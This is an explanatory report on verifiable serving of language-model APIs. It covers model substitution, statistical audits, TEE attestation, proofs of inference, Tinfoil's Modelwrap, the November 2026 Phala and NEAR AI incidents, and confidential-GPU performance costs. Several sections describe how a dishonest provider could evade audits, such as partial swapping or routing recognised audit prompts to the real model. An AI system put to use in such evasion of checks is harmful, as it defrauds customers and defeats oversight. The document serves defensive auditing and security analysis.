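# Why AI API providers have not offered verifiable serving

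## What verifiable serving would prove

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text through an application programming interface (API) to a provider, the company that runs the model. Verifiable serving means that the provider supplies evidence of which model and configuration produced an API response, and that this evidence can be checked without trusting the provider. As of December 2026, some hosts of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, supply parts of this evidence. The large providers of closed-weight models, whose parameters are secret, do not supply it with ordinary API responses.

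Take one request. A law firm's software sends a forty-page contract to an API, names a model, and asks for a list of the termination clauses. A few seconds later the list comes back, with a count of the tokens used and the name of the model. That name is a text field that the provider's server fills in, and nothing ties it to the computation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proofs of API responses, catalogues what could have happened instead. The firm cannot see:

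- the weights, meaning the model's learned parameters. A smaller or older model may have written the list.
- their precision. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory and time and can change the answers.
- the hidden system prompt, the instructions that the provider places ahead of the customer's text.
- the reasoning budget, which limits how long the model works on a problem before it answers.
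- the sampling rule, by which the server picks each token from the probabilities that the model assigns.
- whether the model ran at all. The server may have returned a cached answer to an earlier request.

The provider could also have cut off the last ten pages of the contract before the model read it. All of these save money, and Song thinks none of them shows in the visible text if the provider does it rarely enough.

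The best-known case is model substitution: serving a different, smaller or altered model under the name of the one the customer asked for. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies on the security of model APIs, give the promise that substitution breaks an exact form. Let $M^*$ be the model the customer contracted for and $S$ whatever actually answers. For every request $x$ in the customer's workload, the service must satisfy

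$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon,$$

where $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, hidden reasoning included, and $D$ is a measure of distance that the two sides have agreed on. The small allowance $\epsilon$ is there because the same weights give slightly different numbers on different chips. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens the service really consumed.

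The formula assumes that someone has specified $M^*$. A model's name does not fix a precision, a system prompt or a reasoning budget, so a provider can change all of them without breaking a promise. Verifiable serving would therefore require a provider to state exactly what it will serve and then show that it did so.

### Who is selling the response

Three kinds of company sell API access, and they could not all prove the same things.

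When a developer serves its own closed-weight model, customers cannot inspect the reference copy. But the developer could publish a model commitment, a short value that fixes a set of weights without revealing them, and then show that each response came from those weights. The law firm would learn that it got the same model as last week, and the same model as every other customer who checks against that commitment. It could confirm that the developer used these weights in its safety tests or published benchmarks only if the testers had recorded the commitment too.

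When a provider serves an open-weight model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published files, so a customer can tie a response to that particular model rather than just to an unknown model that stays the same. The provider may still want to keep its serving stack private, which is all the software between the API request and the chip.

Routers resell access to both sorts of model but run none themselves. Evidence about the computation therefore has to come from the company upstream, and a router can add only evidence that it passed the request and the answer along unchanged. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of the problem: a routing service that secretly swaps models to cut costs, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user. If the firm distrusts the router but trusts the developer, weaker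 evidence is enough, namely the developer's digital signature over the request and the response. Such a signature does little to protect the customer against cheating by the developer, since, as Song observes, the developer is the one signing.

### Why testing the answers is not enough

Customers could try to infer the model without the provider's help by sending questions and studying the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main ways of doing this against a provider trying to avoid detection. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but the classifiers scored near 50%, about the same as guessing.

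Comparing whole distributions works better. The auditor collects many answers from the API and many from a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. One such test, model equality testing, had a median power (the probability of flagging a provider that really is cheating) of 77.4% against a range of distortions, using about ten samples per prompt, according to Zhou and colleagues. But a provider can evade the test by swapping the model on only some requests. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test failed to detect a provider that did so on a fifth of requests.

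Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. These carry much more information than the text does, and in principle they would expose even a small change to the weights. But they also shift with the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch, and Cai and colleagues found that an auditor cannot reliably separate this noise from a real substitution. Many customers cannot get log-probabilities at all, because providers restricted them after researchers used them to extract part of OpenAI's production models. A provider that recognises the auditor's questions, for example because they come from a well-known benchmark, can also send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

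Later tests have improved on these results, mostly by taking honest providers more seriously. Two honest hosts of one open-weight model may use different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), different penalties for repetition and different default prompts, and a test with a single reference configuration can mistake any of these for fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by scoring each response under the claimed model. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be how surprising the token was to the model, $H_t$ how surprising the model expected it to be, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. The score of a response is

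$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together. To remove most of that shift, the auditor picks the one temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. The audit flags the provider if that count is too high compared with what the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

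With 200 requests and less than 16 US cents in API charges, the method detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Its false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Two older tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, had zero power on short responses at that rate of substitution. So auditing from text alone can now detect some substitution. But one of the three settings it missed is a swap that a provider might well choose: the previous release of the same model, at the same size, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. There the power was zero at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and only 0.07 at 25% substitution with 200 requests.

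The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on closed-weight models. If a router serves one of these, auditors can instead compare its answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints of 16 models, including Claude and GPT models, to catch resellers that substitute another model on some or all requests. But outsiders can compare the developer's endpoint only with its own past answers, as Zhou and colleagues point out. This reveals a change but not which version was the advertised one.

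*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools a model calls instead of what it writes, because a provider's hidden system prompt can change the text enough to make an honest provider look dishonest. The test caught every substitution across 630 pairs of models, with false alarms in 7% of cases where the provider had added a system prompt. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that this test also relies on one reference configuration, and that a new system prompt or sampling preset may change the choice of tools as well.

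All of these methods assess a batch of answers as a whole. The law firm wants to check a single answer about one contract, which it can't do with any amount of sampling.

### What the evidence could consist of

Evidence about a single response has to come from inside the provider's operation, and researchers have worked out three ways to produce it.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip maker. If that software checks the fingerprint of the model weights before loading them, and signs each response with a key that never leaves the TEE, then each response can be traced back through the weights and software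 to the chip. Checking this requires the signed fingerprint, the chip maker's certificate, and knowledge of what the software does, which comes from reading its code or relying on someone who has. Instead of trusting the provider, the customer trusts the chip maker's root keys and firmware and, as Song adds, the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing.

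A proof of inference lets someone check a response without trusting the chip maker or anyone else, provided that the cryptographic assumptions hold and the checking software is correct. The provider publishes its model commitment once. For each response, it then computes a cryptographic proof that the output follows from the request and the committed weights. The proof can be made zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which keeps the weights and the hidden prompt secret. The checker needs the commitment, the request, the response and the proof, and in Song's design can check them on an ordinary processor. The difficulty is the amount of computation the provider must do to generate the proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it by proving only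 a sample of the model's computation.

Song's version of the proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that matches the committed configuration, and that the shares of incorrect computation and wrongly sampled tokens are both below public thresholds. At the default threshold of one half, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song defends that threshold on the grounds that the shortcuts providers actually take are coarse. For example, sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes all of the computation wrong, so the check catches it. Customers can choose a tighter threshold, but proving it takes more computation. The proof does not show that what an outside tool returned to the model is true, and a correctly served model can still misread the contract.

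In recomputation, someone who holds the model's weights runs the request again and compares the outputs. The checker also needs the full context, including any hidden prompt, the random seed used in sampling, and hardware big enough for the model. A customer of an open-weight host can in principle have all of this, and then doesn't have to trust anyone else. A customer of a closed-weight provider has neither the weights nor the seed, so an auditor must run the check. The customer then has to trust the auditor to be honest, and the provider has to trust the auditor with the weights, its most valuable asset.

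Small numerical differences between machines used to make exact comparison look impractical. In TOPLOC, a method that Zhou and colleagues describe, the provider records compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. These fingerprints tolerate harmless numerical differences but still change with the model, the prompt or the precision. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (ICML 2026) shows that bit-for-bit agreement is possible even without identical hardware, if the provider keeps the right information about how it ran the request and its software avoids certain operations whose order varies between runs.

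Zhou and colleagues counted ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect customers against the provider. A customer cannot adopt any of them alone; the provider has to act first.

### How to sort the obstacles

Verifiable serving depends on the provider's cooperation, so its absence could mean that providers cannot offer it or that they would rather not. Three questions help to separate these explanations for any given obstacle. Does a known method remove it at production scale? What does that method cost? Would the obstacle remain if the engineering were free? An obstacle is technical if the answer to the first question is no and commercial if the answer to the last is yes, and some obstacles are both.

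FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proofs of inference, lets a client verify which model answered. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. No provider could run it on all its traffic at that overhead, so the obstacle counts as technical. But even if the overhead fell to nothing, a provider that likes to move customers to a smaller model at busy hours would lose that freedom by proving what it served, and no advance in cryptography would remove that objection.

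Overhead falls between the two. An overhead of a few percent is an engineering nuisance that some customers would pay to cover, but at seventyfold it is almost meaningless to ask whether they would pay. The figure is useful mainly for showing how far a method has to improve before a provider's refusal to offer it is evidence of the provider's motives. The last question is also the hardest to answer with evidence, because it concerns a hypothetical situation and a provider has little reason to announce that it values being unobserved. The answer often has to be inferred from what the provider stands to gain or lose.

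## What providers offer in late 2026 and what it proves

The evidence providers offer in late 2026 comes mainly from running inference inside TEEs. Several hosts of open-weight models sell this service. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells it for its own models, and OpenAI is testing it with a few customers. Almost all of these companies are trying to prove that they cannot read the prompt, rather than which model answered. Of the companies discussed here, only Tinfoil, a host of open-weight models, fully explains how a customer can check the model.

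### Developers that serve their own models

OpenAI's offer began with data retention, where its policy differed from Anthropic's. By August 2026 Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) repeated the company's promise not to keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request. It also previewed a system that looks for misuse across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI staff only a narrow signal about what it found. Both depend on OpenAI doing as it says. While a model works on a prompt, the text normally sits unencrypted in the machine's memory, where anyone with enough access to the machine could read it.

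Private Inference is meant to close that gap. OpenAI introduced it on September 29, 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25 that a small group of customers had begun testing it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and responses stay encrypted on their way to and from attested hardware, and in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot see them while a query runs. The product is still in alpha. OpenAI has not announced a date for general release, and it has not published a price (Phoenix 凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*).

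OpenAI presents this technology as a way to protect data. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, presents attestation and confidential computing as guarantees about how a provider accesses and processes data. The August statement includes no promise about which model will answer, and the press accounts of Private Inference mention none. If the law firm joined the test, it could get evidence that OpenAI staff cannot read its contract, but nothing announced so far would let it check whether the model it named had written the list of clauses.

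凤凰网 reports that in September Anthropic announced safeguards for enterprises that keep the customer's data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys, and send automated monitoring alerts to the customer. The safeguards change who holds the data but give the customer no new evidence about the computation. Anthropic's only means of providing such evidence is its FlashProve prototype.

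Anthropic has also studied TEEs with the security firm Pattern Labs, and their *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the model as separate goals. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains how a TEE can protect the model. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key to a TEE only after it passes attestation. The TEE then decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the machine's administrators cannot read them. This gives the developer evidence that its weights went to the right machine, but it does not show the customer which weights they were.

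Among developers, Cohere comes closest to verifiable serving. On September 16, 2026 it added confidential computing, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The new tier uses Intel or AMD processors that support TEEs, together with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's inference serving, says that every inference returns an attestation report covering the hardware, software and security policies. When a machine boots, Intel's attestation service compares it with an approved configuration, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Cohere to confirm that they match.

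Kerner could not establish whether this verification happens on every request or only at boot. If it happens only at boot, Cohere could attach the same report to many responses, and the report would describe the machine but not show that any particular response came from it. Govindassamy's list also does not mention the model weights. They may count as part of the software, but a customer would need to know that they do.

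Apple, Google and Meta already run confidential inference in production, according to a LessWrong essay, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The essay cautions that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, third-party network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others. These deployments show that confidential inference can work in mass-market products. But we can learn little from them about model substitution, because someone who taps a button to summarise a message has not asked for a named model, so the company picks the model and can change it without breaking any promise to the user.

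### Hosts of open-weight models

Hosts that specialise in TEEs go further, partly because customers can inspect more of what these hosts run. Tinfoil sells an inference API with client software that checks the attestation automatically. Chutes has a TEE mode that uses Intel's and Nvidia's protections, records the software loaded at startup and accepts only signed software images.

*Private Inference*, by the host Phala, describes a check that the customer's software runs before sending any text. The software asks Phala's gateway for a statement signed by the Intel hardware and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that the gateway cannot replay an old statement. It then verifies the statement on the customer's own computer. If the customer has supplied a list of accepted software releases, the software also confirms that the gateway is running one of them. Responses come with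 signed receipts. The gateway can also pass requests to other hosts, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Chutes, and check their attestations.

Phala also accepts ordinary requests in OpenAI's format. This makes it easy to switch from another API, but it lets a customer use the service for months without looking at the evidence.

Companies can also assemble a service of this kind themselves. Google Cloud rents machines whose processor and GPU both run in a TEE. *OpenPcc* (2026) is an open-source research prototype that adds attestation of both chips, an encrypted channel to the customer and tamper-proof logs of the software. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a commercially available Intel processor and Nvidia H100 GPU.

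The table compares these offers. A yes in the second column means the design hides the prompt from the provider, as long as the TEE is in use and the software inside it is sound.

| Offer and status | Hides the prompt from the provider? | Identifies the running code? | Identifies the weights? | Ties the evidence to one response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API of a large closed-weight provider | No | No | No | No |
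| OpenAI Private Inference, alpha test since November 2026 | Yes | Attested, but OpenAI has not said what code customers can inspect | Not announced | Not announced |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier, on sale since September 2026 | Yes | Yes, against a configuration registered with Intel | Not announced | Cohere says that every inference returns a report, but Kerner could not tell whether the check is per request |
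| Apple, Google and Meta, in production for their own products | Yes | Through attestation | Not advertised | Not advertised |
| Tinfoil, on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes, with Modelwrap | The customer's software can check on each request |
| Phala, on sale | Yes | Yes, if the customer lists accepted releases | Unclear, and may depend on the host behind the gateway | Yes, with signed receipts |
| NEAR AI and Chutes (TEE mode), on sale | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

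The weights column has the fewest clear answers. Tinfoil says it has seen no other inference provider offer its guarantee about weights. Tinfoil competes with these providers, but nothing in their offers contradicts its claim.

### Why a private machine can still run the wrong model

Keeping a prompt private requires an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE and software there that does not leak the text. Neither depends on which model the machine runs, so a host could keep prompts private while serving a model a tenth of the advertised size.

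Identifying the code that runs a model does not identify the model's weights. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains that the hardware measures what the machine contains at launch, before the weights are loaded from a disk.

Suppose a host starts two identical machines, each running a standard serving program that loads whatever model it finds in a certain folder. The folder holds the published weights on the first machine and a quantized copy on the second. The hardware measures the same software on both, so both produce valid reports with the same measurement. Even if the law firm checks the signature, looks up the measurement and reads all the source code, it can't tell which machine has its contract.

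A host could avoid this by building the weights into the software image that the hardware measures. Tinfoil considered this but chose to maintain one image and plug different models into it, because most of the image is the same for every model. The alternative is for the hardware to measure, at launch, a fingerprint of the correct weights and a program that loads only weights matching it. The measurement then covers the weights even though the machine has not read them yet.

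### How Modelwrap ties the weights to the machine

Modelwrap is Tinfoil's open-source tool for doing this. It starts by producing a model commitment. The tool downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights. It then checks the files against the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It arranges the files the same way every time, so anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.

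Modelwrap then divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long, that changes if any part of the data changes. A group of 128 hashes fills a new 4-kilobyte block, which the tool hashes in turn, and it carries on in this way until a single root hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks at the bottom of its tree and four layers of hashes above them. The root hash is the public commitment. The tree takes up little space, because each layer is 128 times smaller than the one below:

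$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \frac{1}{128^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

This agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

Tinfoil then binds the commitment to the inference server by putting the root hash in the kernel command line, a short set of instructions that the operating system receives at startup. The hardware's measurement includes that line, so starting the machine with another model's root hash would change the measurement.

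A part of Linux called dm-verity then enforces the commitment. Whenever the serving program reads a block of the model from the disk, dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the root hash from the command line. If they differ, the read fails and the program never receives the data. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files. The serving program needs no changes, so reviewers don't have to study a special version of it.

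Checking each read also gives stronger protection than checking a digital signature on the model files. A signature check shows only that the files were genuine at that moment, and the host, which controls the disk, could swap them before they load. By contrast, dm-verity checks the data as it enters the TEE.

The customer first has to know that a root hash belongs to the right model. Anyone can check this by running Modelwrap on the published weights, which took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2. A person has to do this only once for each version of a model, and others can reuse the result if they trust whoever did it. Then, before the law firm sends its contract, its software requests the machine's attestation report, verifies the hardware's signature and confirms that the measurement matches what the published software and that root hash should produce. The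 software must also check that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. Otherwise the host could show the report of a machine running the published software and the right model, but send the contract to a different machine.

Tinfoil says that its customers can verify the weights on each request. This convinces the customer at the time, but the customer may later need to convince someone else, such as a client who asks which model reviewed a contract. For that, the customer would need a receipt for the request and the response, signed inside the TEE.

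The slowdown from dm-verity comes almost entirely at startup. When Tinfoil loaded models from a fast disk with nothing already in memory, verification made loading take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, and the model runs at full speed.

The root hash covers only the files on the disk. The serving program could still quantize the weights in memory, add a hidden system prompt or shorten the context, and some programs can accept new weights while running. The hardware measures the program and its launch settings, so a careful reviewer can rule these things out, but only by reading the code.

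A developer can do this without publishing the model. It runs Modelwrap on its own files, and the root hash appears in the attestation report as usual. If the developer uses someone else's machines, it can also encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested TEE. So a closed-weight provider that already serves from TEEs has a known way to add a model commitment. It may be harder to let outsiders examine the serving code, which they need to do to interpret the measurement.

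### What went wrong in November 2026

Two incidents that month tested hosts that had made TEEs their selling point. The background was a study by the security company Dragos, whose researchers had sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained fake login details, so if anyone tried to use them, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

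OpenRouter, a router that resells access to models, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the label "zero data retention" from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). By December 1 it had not named the three providers. Andrew Miller, a researcher who reviews TEE services, reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and that OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after November 11.

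Phala's case is surprising because the company sells only TEE-based inference. Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped the breach if Phala had used it properly, but the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without the full protections. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic passed through software left in this mode.

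The failure was in how Phala operated the server, and the right check could have caught it. A client that sends its prompt only after receiving a valid hardware statement for an approved release should reject a server that bypasses the TEE. But the check has to cover the machine that handles the prompt. If a gateway sits in front of that machine, a valid report from the gateway is enough only if the gateway verifies the machine and the customer can confirm that it does. Customers who used Phala through OpenRouter were in a weaker position still, because OpenRouter connected to Phala on their behalf.

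At NEAR AI the machine was in the right mode, but the software inside it was at fault. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, to run code on one inference server. On November 8 the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. They also downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached 18 agents on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations from its Private Chat service. Miller adds that NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions.

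A customer's check would have passed in this case, because the hardware correctly identified the software that NEAR AI had loaded. The security flaw was in that software. The measurement was taken at launch, so a later takeover of the running program would not have changed it. NEAR AI did not report any tampering with models or answers. But in principle, an intruder who can run code inside a TEE can alter a response before it leaves, or sign it with the machine's key, and the customer would see nothing wrong. Evidence about the weights is exposed to the same risk because it relies on the same software.

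Attestation therefore protects customers only as well as someone has reviewed the code, and so far volunteers and small companies have done much of that work. One of them, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July. Its reviewers noticed the missing password in August but did not find the two flaws that the intruder later used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this family of software, a 2025 review of the framework that Phala and NEAR AI both build on, and of no bug bounty programme covering these services.

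The work is hard even for Miller. In November a researcher who goes by KTibow reported a weakness in the end-to-end encryption of Venice, which resells private inference. The weakness could have let a Venice insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed it.

A customer who relies on attestation therefore needs an up-to-date list of releases that somebody competent has examined. The hardware will keep signing valid reports for a vulnerable release after the host has fixed the flaw, so a client that still accepts the old release has no protection if a server goes back to it. Every update also produces a new measurement, which somebody has to review before customers can safely accept it. Public logs of attestations record what a host was running on a given day, so the law firm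 could at least use one to find out later whether its contract had gone to a machine with the flawed software.

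## Trusted hardware: speed, chip coverage and physical access

To attest its responses, a provider has to run its GPUs in confidential mode, which encrypts data and commands whenever they travel between chips. The encryption takes time, and a provider that loses a tenth of its throughput needs about a ninth more GPUs to serve the same customers. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, the loss ranged from nothing measurable to about half of throughput. Most of that variation comes from differences in software and load, which a provider can partly control.

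### Where confidential mode costs time

On an AI server, an ordinary processor runs the serving program and sends commands to the GPUs, which do the arithmetic. A large model uses several GPUs at once. Confidential mode is designed for an attacker who can read or alter anything that leaves a chip, so the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured this slowdown for Tinfoil, which incurs it on every token it serves. They found almost no slowdown in the arithmetic itself.

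Confidential mode slows data transfers between the processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU reads the processor's memory directly. In confidential mode, the processor encrypts the data and copies it into a shared staging area called the bounce buffer, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. On a B300, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, this cut the fastest kind of transfer from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11. A provider notices the slowdown when it loads a model's weights, but generating a token after that moves only a few kilobytes between the processor and the GPU.

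The overhead on commands is larger. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the processor submits each one over a channel that confidential mode encrypts. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed one submission on a B200, another Blackwell GPU. It took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, or about 12 microseconds more. They treat the added time as a minimum because it rose to about 31 microseconds on a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode.

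GPUs that share a model exchange partial results, often after every layer, over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18% less bandwidth in this mode and, for short messages, a delay of 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The older Hopper generation leaves the links unencrypted, yet Verma and Drean found nearly the same added delay there. They conclude that the delay comes from fixed bookkeeping in the GPU's firmware rather than from encryption. The switch between Blackwell GPUs can normally save time by adding up their partial results, but it lies outside the protected area, so in confidential mode the GPUs have to add them up themselves.

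### Why a single graph removes most of the slowdown

To see how much the command channel matters, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates decode, the phase in which a model generates its answer token by token. The program has 36 layers, launches 181 kernels per step, and uses no serving software. They ran it in eager mode, where the processor submits every kernel separately, and in graph mode, where the processor records the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and the GPU then replays it on a single command.

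| Mode | Time per step, confidential mode off | Time per step, confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, 181 submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| One graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

With confidential mode off, the graph saves only about 5%. The 181 submissions take roughly 0.6 milliseconds in total, and the processor makes most of them while the GPU is still busy with earlier kernels. With confidential mode on, the processor cannot submit commands fast enough, so the GPU repeatedly waits for the next one. The graph replaces these submissions with one per step, so confidential mode adds little delay.

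Asad and Grunseid turn this into a rule of thumb:

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx \text{submissions per step} \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

For Asad and Grunseid's own eager result, the rule predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds for 181 submissions, but the measured difference is 3.7, or about 20 microseconds each. The rule is more accurate for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, which splits its graph at every attention layer and so still makes about 185 submissions per step. When vLLM answered eight requests at once with a 9-billion-parameter model, confidential mode cut its output from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Each step produces eight tokens, so the steps lengthened from about 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8, an increase of 2.3 that is close to the predicted 2.2. Larger batches make each step longer without adding submissions, and Asad and Grunseid expect the loss of output to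 shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes providers use in production.

A second delay remains even with larger batches. After each step, the processor reads the new token back from the GPU. Normally the serving program requests the copy and goes on to prepare the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the program stops until it arrives, leaving the GPU idle. On the standard version of SGLang, the serving program that NEAR AI used, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one GPU. The GPU also drew less power because it spent more time waiting.

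The fix is to hand the copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program never waits for it. With this and a few related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU ran within 1% of its normal speed at every load from one to 32 simultaneous requests. In a wider set of tests with varied prompt and answer lengths, the median loss of speed was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%.

Some other methods of speeding up a model, such as speculative decoding, work less well in confidential mode. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This adds data transfers between the processor and the GPU, and Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. A provider that depends on speculative decoding would have to adapt it or give up part of the speedup.

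### Two benchmarks and why they disagree

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small performance loss. But their test design makes it hard to get a low figure by accident. Each comparison uses the same server, disks and GPUs, and changes only whether confidential mode is on. They restarted the machine between runs after an early test showed a 16% loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2%. A previous run had left the GPU in a bad state.

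Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. They sent it 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer, and ran the test five times in each mode. The slowdown was about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. They estimate a slowdown of 1 to 3% for a well-configured system and 30 to 40% for standard software or badly suited workloads.

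*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Anonym, a Mozilla company, tested one H100, a Hopper GPU, rented from Google Cloud. The throughput gap between confidential and ordinary mode was 17.7% for Mistral-7B at 10 requests a second and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. When they instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the gaps ranged from 11.5% to 20.2%. The Qwen model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in ordinary mode.

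Part of the disagreement comes from how the loss is calculated. Asad and Grunseid divide the lost throughput by the normal throughput, whereas the Mozilla team divides it by the lower, confidential throughput, which gives a larger percentage. The Mozilla results are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% when calculated Asad and Grunseid's way. The Mozilla team's own percentages are still useful because they measure how much extra capacity a provider would need to make up for the loss.

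The fixed-rate test also overloaded the GPU. Ten requests arrived every second, but in the second test the GPU never completed more than about 1.5 Mistral requests a second. Requests piled up, and the average wait for a first token was 280 seconds even without confidential mode. These results come from a fully loaded GPU, which should favour confidential mode because fixed overhead makes up a smaller share of a busy step. In Verma and Drean's tests of the Kimi K2.6 model on eight B300s, for example, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118% with a single short request but by 49% with 32 long ones.

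The hardware does not obviously explain the higher losses either. A single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt, and Verma and Drean found less overhead on Hopper than on Blackwell. Model size may matter more. On an H200, another Hopper GPU, Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 8% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion, because the GPU does more arithmetic between crossings when it runs the larger model. Wang and colleagues saw a bigger loss with Qwen3-30B-A3B than with the smaller Mistral-7B, but the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses.

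That leaves software as the most likely cause. The Mozilla paper does not name its serving program or mention any patches for confidential mode. Based on tests of vLLM without such patches, Verma and Drean suggest planning for about 14% overhead on saturated Hopper GPUs, which is close to the Mozilla figure for Mistral. The match is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues did not profile the server to see where the time went.

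Most other studies found losses nearer the low end. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on B300s with patched software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% on H100s at ETH Zurich, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. Cai and colleagues also tested an H100 in confidential computing mode as a possible defense against model substitution. The table gives each result as a share of normal throughput.

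| Study | GPUs | Software or load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Patched SGLang, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Standard SGLang, small model | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Unnamed software, more requests than the GPU could handle | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | vLLM without patches, 1 to 32 requests at once | 30–48% |
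| Nvidia | B300s | Patched SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
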